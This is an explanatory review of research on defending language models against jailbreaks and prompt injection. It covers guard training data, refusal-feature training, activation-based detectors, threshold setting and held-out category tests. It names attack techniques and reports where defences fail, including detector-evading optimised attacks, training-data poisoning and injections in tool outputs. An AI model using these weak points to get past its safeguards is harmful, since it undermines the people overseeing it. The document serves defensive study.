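The demonstrations had to match the attack. Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time when the defence used fixed demonstrations of ReNeLLM, which is no better than with demonstrations of plain harmful requests. But the search model nearly always retrieved the right kind of demonstration, even when the store held only 8 to 16 demonstrations of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM among up to 50,000 others.

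Retrieval appears to have protected models less well than the fine-tuned guard, and Skeleton Key still succeeded in 33% of attempts on one of the three models. The search model also roughly doubled the memory required, and the time to complete a standard knowledge test rose from 49 to 81 seconds. Average accuracy on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but those tests contain no harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so they don't measure whether the model refuses such requests more often.

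The position of a demonstration can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed demonstration to every prompt. Without it, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 63.5% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B. Placing it at the start of the prompt lowered the rate to 58.0%, placing it in the middle of the attacker's sample dialogues lowered it to 42.5%, and placing it after the user's final request lowered it to 4.2%. They argue that each sample dialogue moves the model's internal state a little further towards compliance, and a refusal just before the answer moves it back.

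This defence needs no observed attacks because it uses the same demonstration against every attack. It reduced Crescendo's success rate on the same model from 77% to zero. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. But because the demonstration is fixed, attackers who discover it can tell the model to disregard it.

Demonstrations can also make a defence worse. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two common kinds of safety instruction: role prompts, which tell the model that it is a safe assistant, and task prompts, which tell it that its task is to respond safely. They added three demonstrations of refusals to each and attacked the models with six jailbreaks. On one standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose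 by 2.2 percentage points on average with role prompts and fell by 8.7 points with task prompts.

The average gain for role prompts depends on leaving out a model running in reasoning mode, which the average for task prompts includes. That model's share of safe responses fell by 13.2 points, and including it turns the gain into a loss of 0.9 points. With task prompts, demonstrations reduce safety on average whether or not that model is included. Even three harmless questions with ordinary answers lowered one model's share of safe responses from 96.5% to 75.3% with a task prompt, although they raised another's by 4.7 points. A developer therefore has to test demonstrations with the exact model and instructions in use.

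### Choosing one demonstration from many

A developer can also use observed attacks to select a demonstration. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected 220 candidates and tried all of them on 99 attacks for each of 23 language models. They then gave each model's best demonstration to other models and tested those models on 550 attacks.

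A demonstration chosen for one model protected another best when the two models behaved alike. Demonstrations chosen for the model whose responses most resembled the target's lowered the attack success rate by 33 percentage points on average, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The reduction was 22 points when a language model judged the answers. By the phrase-based measure, a demonstration chosen for another model from the same company did no better than one picked at random.

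Most of this protection came from refusing more prompts of all kinds. With their own best demonstrations, the 23 models answered 41% of harmless prompts, down from 73%. On attacks outside the tuning set, harmful answers fell about as much as harmless ones. The study measured how defences carry over between models, and its 550 test attacks do not represent a new attack category.

Choosing the best of many candidates on a small set of attacks also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 220 demonstrations had a true attack success rate of 50%, and chance affected each result independently, the best would still appear to have a rate of about 36% on 99 attacks. The developer needs a separate set of attacks to measure how well the chosen demonstration works.

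### Training the model itself on one technique

Refusal training can also start from a narrow set of attacks. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, many-shot attacks that end in a refusal, and number puzzles that the model must solve by following examples in the prompt. They built the attacks by shuffling existing questions and answers into prompts of different lengths, so the 4,000 figure is again the number of training samples, not observed attacks.

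They then attacked the model with up to 48 sample dialogues. On harmful questions from the collection used in training, one judge rated 56% of responses as appropriate before training and 98% after. On two collections not used in training, the share rose from 71% to 99% and from 79% to 96%. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. In long harmless conversations, however, judges who compared responses side by side preferred the original model's.

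The variety of the training attacks mattered as well as their number. Some attacks imitated, in different ways, the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery report that without these examples, training did not generalize beyond the training set. They tested one small model and one technique.

### How many attacks to observe

A developer who repeats the Rapid Response experiment first has to decide when to start training. Most of the defences Peng and colleagues tested improved when given more observed attacks, but waiting for more attacks delays training.

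Suppose again that monitoring catches one in twenty successful attacks. If the developer waits for 30 examples before training, about 600 attacks will succeed first. If the developer instead trains after the first example, about 20 attacks succeed before the update. If the update cuts the success of variants by 93.6%, only about 37 of the remaining 580 succeed, for a total of about 57. The developer can retrain whenever new examples arrive. This calculation assumes that the attackers continue at the same rate with variants of the same technique. Where a single harmful answer could do great damage, Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate.

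Starting from one example can multiply a mistake. If monitoring flags a harmless message as a jailbreak, the generating model turns it into 1,000 training attacks. An attacker might plant such a message to poison the training data. At Sangfor, where engineers repeat this cycle for each new threat, a person confirms the examples before training starts, partly to prevent such poisoning.

### How to generate the attacks

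Peng and colleagues ask the generating model to imitate a whole attack. Ming and colleagues use a more controlled method, in which a language model reads the 30 or more examples and writes rules for rewriting requests, such as using the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese. The model then applies combinations of these rules to plain requests that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. Each disguised request keeps its original label, which reduces the risk of mislabelling a harmless request as an attack. A second program still checks every label.

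Three language models write the attacks, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses some of the requests. Using three models does not help when all of them are weak at the same thing. Sangfor's system twice failed to learn an attack in a language with little training data because the models wrote that language poorly, and the engineers had to take over. A developer should therefore read a sample of the output before generating thousands of attacks, especially in unusual languages and encodings.

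### Harmless look-alikes

A harmless look-alike is a prompt that uses the same disguise as an attack but contains an acceptable request. In the game with the hidden word, a user might ask the forgetful butler what is for dinner. Without look-alikes in the training data, a guard can learn to block every prompt that features a butler.

Before its update for role-play, Sangfor's guard detected 97.4% of role-play attacks but also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts. Ming and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the new training data.

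| New training data for role-play | Samples | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Everything generated | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Only samples that the old guard found hard | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard samples and some easy ones | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

A sample counted as hard if the old guard misjudged it at least once in eight tries or was unsure of its answer. The hard samples were mostly harmless, so training on them alone made the guard miss more attacks. Adding some easy samples, particularly attacks, restored the balance using little more than half of the generated data.

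The update hardly changed the detection rate, so a developer who measured only detection would have seen no reason for it. A test on general traffic could also have missed how often the old guard blocked harmless role-play. If 500 of a service's 100,000 daily messages were harmless role-play, the old guard would block about 335 of them. That would add only a third of a percentage point to the overall false positive rate, but two in three of the users sending these messages would find the service unusable.

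For a new attack technique, 20% to 30% of Ming and colleagues' harmless samples are look-alikes, and the rest are ordinary safe requests disguised the same way as the attacks. For a new harm category, all the harmless samples are look-alikes. For instance, a guard for gambling requests trains on harmless messages about gambling, such as requests for help with quitting, so it can't succeed by blocking the whole subject.

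### Where to set the threshold

Peng and colleagues set the retrained guard's threshold on its training data to hold the refusal rate steady. A guard is usually more confident about messages it has trained on than about new ones, so this threshold will tend to block more new messages than intended. Setting the threshold on harmless messages the guard hasn't trained on avoids this.

The number of fresh harmless messages needed to set the threshold depends on the false positive rate the developer will accept. To aim for 0.1%, the developer can score 20,000 messages and set the threshold so that the guard blocks 20 of them. The true rate will then probably lie between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 1,000 messages, the threshold would depend on the single highest score, and the true rate would have a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%.

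Messages taken straight from live traffic will include some attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a sample of 20,000 contains about 20, and a good guard will give them the highest scores. The developer would then mistake those attacks for false positives and set the threshold just low enough to block them, which is much too high. Someone has to read the highest-scoring messages and remove the attacks before the threshold is set.

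### A worked data budget

The budget below is for one new technique on a service that accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%. It assumes that a fifth of the generated attacks fail the quality checks.

| Purpose | Data | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Observed attacks | 1 at first, up to 30 later |
| Training | Generated attacks | 1,250, of which 1,000 are usable |
| Training | Ordinary harmless messages | 750 |
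| Training | Harmless look-alikes | 250 |
| Threshold | Ordinary harmless messages | 20,000 |
| Testing | Attacks with the same technique | 200 |
| Testing | Attacks with variants of it | 200 |
| Testing | Harmless look-alikes | 500 |
| Testing | Ordinary harmless messages | 20,000 |

Training takes about 2,000 samples, while setting the threshold and running the tests takes about 41,000. Nearly all of those 41,000 are ordinary messages, which a busy service receives in less than a day. The 400 test attacks are harder to obtain. They should not come from the model that generated the training attacks, because both sets might then share phrases that real attackers do not use. Security testers can write some, and others can come from published research or live traffic.

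With 200 attacks in each test, a measured detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the guard does much worse on variants than on the original technique. The 500 look-alikes are enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 2% from one of 5%.

If the detection rate is high on the original technique but low on variants, the developer should first make the generated attacks more varied, for example by using another generating model or more observed examples. If the guard blocks too many look-alikes, adding look-alikes to the training data should help more than raising the threshold, which would also let attacks through. After either change, the developer needs new test data if they used the old results to choose between versions of the guard.

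Covering six techniques would require six times as many attacks and look-alikes, or about 12,000 training samples, 2,400 test attacks and 3,000 test look-alikes. The 40,000 ordinary messages for setting the threshold and running the final test would not increase, because one guard with one threshold screens for all six techniques.

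## Choosing training that carries over to other categories

The data budget above is for defending against known attack techniques. More examples of those techniques may give little protection against an attack category that is absent from the data. A developer can also change what the examples contain, how the training uses them, and which model to start from.

### Plain harmful requests in place of jailbreaks

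The easiest option is to collect no jailbreaks. One version of *AttentionSwitch* used only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones as training data.

The method scales the outputs of 20% of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The scaling factor for each selected head depends on the token being processed. Training selects the heads and learns the factors together, so that the model refuses the harmful examples and answers the harmless ones as before. Training sets only about 10,000 numbers, while the models have billions of weights.

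Learning so few numbers helps when examples are scarce. Fine-tuning all the weights of five open models on 30 examples made them reject 96.1% of attacks on average, but they answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts. With the same examples, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.6% of attacks and answered 97.7% of the harmless prompts. A version of AttentionSwitch that used the same factors for every prompt rejected only 82.9% of attacks.

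The harmful half of those 30 examples contained five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five GCG attacks, which add a computer-generated string to a request. Replacing these with 15 plain requests gave almost the same average. In both cases, the models wrongly refused about 10% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 8.6% without the defence.

The averages are nearly tied because adding jailbreaks to the training data helped some models and hurt others. On three of the five models, it cut the share of attacks that the model failed to reject from 1.5% to 0.3%. On the other two, it raised that share from 6.7% to 8.2%.

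The benchmark also gives most of its weight to one kind of attack. Six of its nine prompt types add a computer-generated string, and the undefended models already rejected 74% of those prompts. The table shows average rejection rates by type, excluding plain requests, along with the share of harmless questions the models wrongly refused.

| Harmful training examples | Added strings (six types) | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | Harmless questions refused |
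|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 74% | 57% | 49% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 97% | 94% | 94% | 10.3% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 98% | 94% | 92% | 11.4% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98% | 99% | 98% | 11.1% |
| 5 of each | 98% | 89% | 92% | 10.1% |
| 20 of each | 99% | 98% | 98% | 13.0% |

The benchmark could therefore show a difference, at least for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. The second row is good evidence that a defence can stop some techniques without being trained on any jailbreaks. One likely reason is that these attacks often leave the harmful request readable, so a model that is more likely to refuse plain harmful requests also refuses many disguised ones.

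That explanation gives less reason to expect the defence to generalize to ciphers, rare languages or attacks spread over several turns. None of the nine types centres on these, so the benchmark could not have revealed a failure on them. The tests of harmless prompts also leave out role-play, so a developer would need to check harmless role-play before deploying the defence.

Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed more often. The researchers ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with the 15 plain requests. The models rejected 85% of these attacks on average, compared with about 95% of the ordinary versions. The lowest rejection rate for any combination of model and attack was 71%.

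### Variety against volume

The same experiment is a rare test of variety with the number of examples held fixed, since four of the training sets contain 15 harmful examples each. Variety did not help in this test. The mixed set was the most varied but gave the worst protection against human-written jailbreaks, even though it contained five of them and the plain set contained none. Using four times as many examples of the same mix raised rejection of those jailbreaks from 89% to 98%, and rejection of PAIR, which was never in the training data, from 92% to 98%.

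The result is too fragile to be conclusive. The mixed set's shortfall comes almost entirely from two of the five models, and the study reports repeat runs only for that set. Five examples may also be too few to learn anything about a family. The 15 human-written jailbreaks could contain more techniques than the mixed set, because all they have in common is that people wrote them.

A stronger experiment would vary which techniques go into the training data as well as how many. With six techniques and 600 examples per guard, a developer could train six guards on a single technique each and 15 guards on two techniques each, one for every possible pair, with 300 examples of each technique. The developer could then test all the guards on a technique outside the six and compare the average result for the single-technique guards with the average for the pairs. Averaging would separate the value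 of variety from the luck of choosing a useful technique.

Another approach is to measure how far each new attack lies from the training examples. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) describes fine-tuning three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to refuse jailbreaks. The 47 training prompts came from a collection of more than 80,000 and had many close neighbours in it. The test used 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the training prompts, measured in each model's own embeddings.

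Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evaluation Game* that refusal rates were highly correlated with distance from the training prompts in all three model families. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning generalizes only to prompts close to those used in training.

If that is right, a developer should spread a small training set over many kinds of attack, because a second example close to the first protects against mostly the same prompts. But this is an inference, because the experiment did not compare the 47 prompts with an equally large set chosen to lie far apart. Embedding distance also depends on both the subject of a request and its disguise, so a distant prompt may use a familiar technique to ask about an unfamiliar subject.

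A classifier trained on broad data can perform only modestly worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the public WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on jailbreaks from a related collection. Restricting the test to the 412 prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it lowered the classifier's F1 from 94.2 to 90.1. Because the selection changed wording and strategy together, the test cannot separate their effects.

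Local generalization also limits what generated variants can do. Wang and colleagues analyse this with a game on a circle of circumference 1. Suppose an attacker has five attacks spaced evenly around the circle. After each successful attack, the trainer adds that attack to the training data, along with copies shifted by a third or two thirds of the circle. Training on an example protects every point within a distance ε of it.

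The smallest distance between a shifted copy and a different attack is 1/15, the gap between 1/3 and 2/5. If ε is smaller than that, the copies cover none of the other attacks, and all five succeed once. If ε is slightly larger, the copies cover some of the other attacks, and at most three succeed. For a developer, the number of generated variants matters less than whether they are close to attacks that people will use.

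### Training a model to refuse without its usual cue

A developer can also make the training harder without changing the plain requests. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* by interfering with the model's internal signals that a request is harmful.

Yu and colleagues define the refusal feature as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Ball and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that many jailbreaks work partly by weakening a similar signal. Yu and colleagues therefore remove the feature from the model's activations during training and still require the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to learn other ways of recognising harm. Because training changes the activations, they recalculate the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training,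 they leave the feature in place.

The training data contained 5,000 plain harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 harmless questions that sound risky, but no jailbreaks. For comparison, the team trained the same models on the same data without removing the feature. The table gives attack success rates averaged over GCG, PAIR, a set of human-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated mutation.

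| Model | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 9% |

Both kinds of training used identical examples, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the method. On Llama 3, ordinary training on 5,000 requests did not lower the attack success rate on average, while training on the same requests with the feature removed halved it. The models wrongly refused few additional questions. On 100 harmless questions that sound risky, Llama 3 and Gemma answered about as many as before training, and Mistral answered 88% instead of 92%.

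Training on a real attack did not carry over as well. One comparison method keeps regenerating GCG strings and trains the model against them. On Mistral, it lowered GCG's success rate from 58% with ordinary refusal training to 23%, but lowered PAIR's only from 43% to 40%. Training with the refusal feature removed lowered PAIR's success rate to 22%. It also needed only about 1.5 forward passes per training step, compared with 2,566 for the method that generates GCG strings.

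Some of the GCG attacks that still succeeded against the trained Llama model made it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. A developer could do that without collecting jailbreaks, by using plain requests in other languages and styles.

A single direction may also miss part of what jailbreaks do. In one of the models Ball and colleagues studied, most of the effect that jailbreaks shared lay outside the harmfulness direction. *Steering Beyond the Support* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this by simulating many kinds of shift in a model's activations. Its method starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses and, without using any jailbreaks, searches for directions that lead to a jailbroken state. It then trains a correction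 that moves the simulated states back towards refusal and leaves harmless requests unchanged.

Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the region occupied by real jailbreaks, which may explain the improvement. The protection depends on that coverage, so a new category of jailbreak could still succeed if it moves the model in a direction the simulated states don't cover.

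### Removing the shift caused by an image

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* describes a defence for image-reading models that corrects activations without further training. It averages the activations for 50 successful jailbreaks and, separately, for 50 refused requests, then takes the direction from the refusal average to the jailbreak average. For each new prompt, the system runs the model with and without the image and measures how far the image moves the activations along that direction. If this movement is a large enough part of the total shift, the system subtracts it.

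In the earlier test across harm categories, every attack paired an openly harmful text request with an image. The attacks used to fit a direction on one category therefore had the same format as the attacks used to test it on the others.

In the same study, the researchers tested transfer to new techniques more directly by applying the direction to five attacks that manipulate images or shuffle their content, none of which they had used to calculate it. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the defence reduced the attacks' success rates from 64–85% to 9–15%. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 12% for an attacker who ignored it.

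The defence was less reliable when the attack moved the harmful meaning from the text to the image. On one dataset of such attacks, it reduced the success rate on the same model from 67% to 35%. The direction came from requests whose text was openly harmful, so the form of the training examples limited the protection.

The method does not cover text-only jailbreaks. The system can delete an image and see how the model reacts to the text alone, but it cannot delete the disguise from a written jailbreak without knowing which words contain the request. The developer does know the original request during training, and *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses it to train a model to refuse a disguised request just as it refuses the plain one. The paper trains on 100 such pairs, with disguises written by PAIR, and tests on 100 other requests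 in the same format. This test measures protection against new requests, so a developer would still have to test this training on other disguises.

### Detectors that learn only from harmless prompts

A guard can also learn what harmless prompts look like and flag any prompt that differs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer.

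The detector keeps a fixed bank of reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the bank by closeness to the new prompt and records where the nearest harmless prompts fall in that ranking. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer. A jailbreak typically starts near harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. A standard outlier detector, fitted only on rank sequences from harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences.

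On Llama 2 7B, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.94 over ten attacks and varied little between them. This means it scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt 94% of the time. In a test that included harmless prompts with alarming keywords, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of those with alarming keywords.

The 95% probably does not describe the average attack. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would mean detecting about 71% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and about 19% at the 0.1% rate assumed in the data budget above. A detector that generalizes evenly across attacks can therefore still be too imprecise to block messages by itself, though it could select messages for a slower check.

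Detectors of this kind may also flag unfamiliar harmless prompts as attacks. Zhang and colleagues took their ordinary harmless prompts from a single instruction dataset. Alarming keywords cause some false positives, but a harmless message in Morse code might also produce an unusual sequence, so developers should test such messages separately.

Following a prompt through every layer seems to make the detector harder to evade. An earlier detector, HiddenDetect, compares activations in a few chosen layers with a fixed refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks to look harmless in those layers, and the attacks obtained a harmful answer without being detected in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it on Vicuna. A signal that many known jailbreaks share can therefore help against unfamiliar techniques but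 still fail against an attacker who knows the detector relies on it.

### Larger models and longer training

Developers can also choose the model's size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as spam detection. In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

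Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer attacks, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. A developer with few examples and plenty of computing power may do better with a larger guard, although it also needs more computation to run on every message.

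Howe and colleagues then tested the trained classifiers on attacks that differed from those in training. All the attacks insert a string of tokens chosen to mislead the classifier.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG string at the end | String from BEAST, a weaker search method, at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG string at the end | Small models improved somewhat, larger ones less |
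| GCG string at the end | GCG string inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No model size gave reliable protection |

The first two rows are a reason to train on the strongest attack available. The last two show that size extends protection only so far. Moving the string to the start of the text looks like a minor variant to a person, but it was enough to defeat the largest classifiers. (The researchers ran that test only once per model because it was expensive.)

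This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that training on added strings stopped DeepInception, which hides a request in nested fiction. One possible explanation is that the models differed before this training. Fu and colleagues used chat models, most of which already refused many harmful requests, so the training may have strengthened a general tendency to refuse. Howe and colleagues' classifiers had no such tendency and may have learned mainly to ignore strings at the end of a text. If so, a developer who wants protection against attacks not used in training should start from a model that already recognises plain harmful requests well. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of model the same attacks.

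More compute also helps the attacker. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate against a classifier with twice as much adversarial training by using less than twice as much compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. When the attack differed from the one used in training, extra training increased the compute the attacker needed by even less, so a developer cannot count on longer training against one attack to make up for a category missing from the training data.

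## Testing on categories left out of training

A developer can estimate how well a defence will cope with an unfamiliar attack category by leaving a known category out of the training data and testing the defence on it. The result of this held-out category test will be too optimistic if the held-out attacks resemble the training data in ways that future attacks will not.

### The test step by step

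A transfer matrix trains each guard on a single technique. Here, each guard trains on every group of attacks except one.

1. Fix the grouping before training anything, and write down the rules for assigning attacks to groups. Maple and colleagues require explicit boundaries and rules that always put the same attack in the same category. Such rules stop anyone from moving an awkward technique to another group after seeing the results.
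2. Remove near-duplicates by comparing prompts across groups, both by wording and by embedding. Keep generated variants in the same group as the attack they imitate.
3. Leave out one whole group, including every prompt that combines its techniques with others. Leave out its harmless look-alikes too, since a developer would have none for a category that does not exist yet.
4. Train the guard, and choose its threshold and all other settings using only the remaining data.
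5. Test the guard on the left-out attacks, their look-alikes, and ordinary harmless messages that it has not trained on.
6. Put the group back, leave out the next one and retrain from scratch, until every group has had its turn.
7. Report the detection rate and false positive rate for every group, and name the worst.

A random split of the same data is a useful comparison for a split that leaves categories out of training. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both kinds of split to test detectors of attacks on AI agents. Whenever it leaves out a family of attacks, it also leaves out harmless sessions from the same machines, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising the machine.

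A detector can have a high average catch rate and still miss almost every attack of one kind. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested Zhang and colleagues' layer-by-layer detector on twelve families of jailbreak. The detector's reference bank holds only harmless and plainly harmful requests, so all twelve families were new to it. On Llama 3 8B, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, it caught 74% of attacks on average. It caught 96% of AutoDAN prompts but only one of 500 prompts from SAA, a family that combines a fixed template with a computer-generated suffix. Because attackers look for such gaps, the catch rate on the worst family can matter more than the average.

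The team also tested the detector with examples of the SAA family in its bank. They replaced 200 of the bank's 800 harmful prompts with either SAA-style prompts or, as a control, ordinary harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, the SAA-style prompts did not help against SAA, and average detection of the other eleven families was 10%, compared with 42% in the control. On Llama 3, the SAA-style prompts raised detection of SAA to 100%, while average detection of the other families was 73%, compared with 79% in the control. A random split could easily have missed the weakness against SAA, because it puts some of every family in both training and test data.

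### What each kind of split measures

| Split | What the developer leaves out | Novelty that the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual prompts | Often none, because the same request and technique can be on both sides |
| By request | Every prompt built from certain requests | A new request under a known technique |
| By technique | Every prompt that uses one technique | A new technique in a known category, or only a variant if a close relative stays in training |
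| By attack category | Every technique in one category | A new attack category |
| By dataset | Everything from one source | New wording and format, and sometimes a new technique as well |
| By date | Everything after a certain day | Whatever mix attackers produced in that period |

A random split is almost useless for testing a guard on unseen attacks when most of the attacks are generated variants. If a language model writes 1,000 imitations of one attack and the developer randomly holds out 200, the test measures only whether the guard recognises that attack after training on the other 800 imitations.

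Test sets are commonly split by request, which is easy to mistake for testing on unseen attacks. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that inserts punctuation marks into prompts to disrupt jailbreaks. They learned where to put the marks from ten harmful requests, each combined with 22 attacks, and tested the defence on 1,120 other requests combined with the same 22 attacks. The test covers a wide range of attacks, but none of them was new to the defence.

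Test data can also leak into training. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found that 47 contained or probably contained such leakage. In an experiment on detecting vulnerable code, adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised F1 by about 8 to 11 points out of 100.

Removing exact copies of the test attacks from the training data is not enough if the rest of that data comes from the same source as the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined PIGuard, a prompt injection detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. None of the test's attack strings were in PIGuard's training data, but 1,116 other BIPIA inputs were. On AgentDojo, where the injections are in records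 returned by an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 2.1%.

Liu also found a case where overlap did not help. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The format of the training data seems to have mattered more than the attacks' exact wording. A developer should therefore leave whole sources out of training, as well as matching prompts.

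### Fomin's test on left-out datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much an ordinary test overstates performance on prompts from a new source. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless emails and questions. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four open models with 2 to 27 billion weights to estimate the probability that a prompt is malicious.

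Fomin compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leaving out one dataset at a time. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. The other method tests on one dataset after training on all the others. Fomin counted two similar datasets as one, so there were 17 rounds.

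The main measure was AUROC (also called AUC), the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the share of malicious-harmless prompt pairs in which the malicious prompt scores higher, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 on Qwen 3.5 2B. Testing on the official test sets, which six of the datasets have, didn't reveal the drop either, as the Llama probe's AUC on them was 0.997. The table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on these test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

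| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
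| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps between them mean little. The probe's false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when it had not trained on them, so leaving harmless data out of training in some tests is also useful.

Part of the gap may come from inconsistent scores across probes rather than poor ranking. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, and AUC needs both, so Fomin pooled the scores from 17 separately trained probes. If some probes give higher scores overall than others, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Consistent with this, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Inconsistent scores are still a problem in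 practice, because a developer has to choose a threshold before the new attacks arrive.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a probe can classify them all correctly by recognising the dataset. Fomin tested how easy this is by training a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, where guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was 96.6% accurate using features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. Using the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

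To find out which features a probe uses as shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight w of each feature in the full probe with its weight w₋ᵢ after removing dataset i:

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 10 in the full probe, 9 after removing most datasets, and 2 after removing a collection of emails. Its retention is 0.2, so most of its weight came from the emails. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The Llama share depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

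Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would look like real signs of an attack to someone who checked only those rates. But removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

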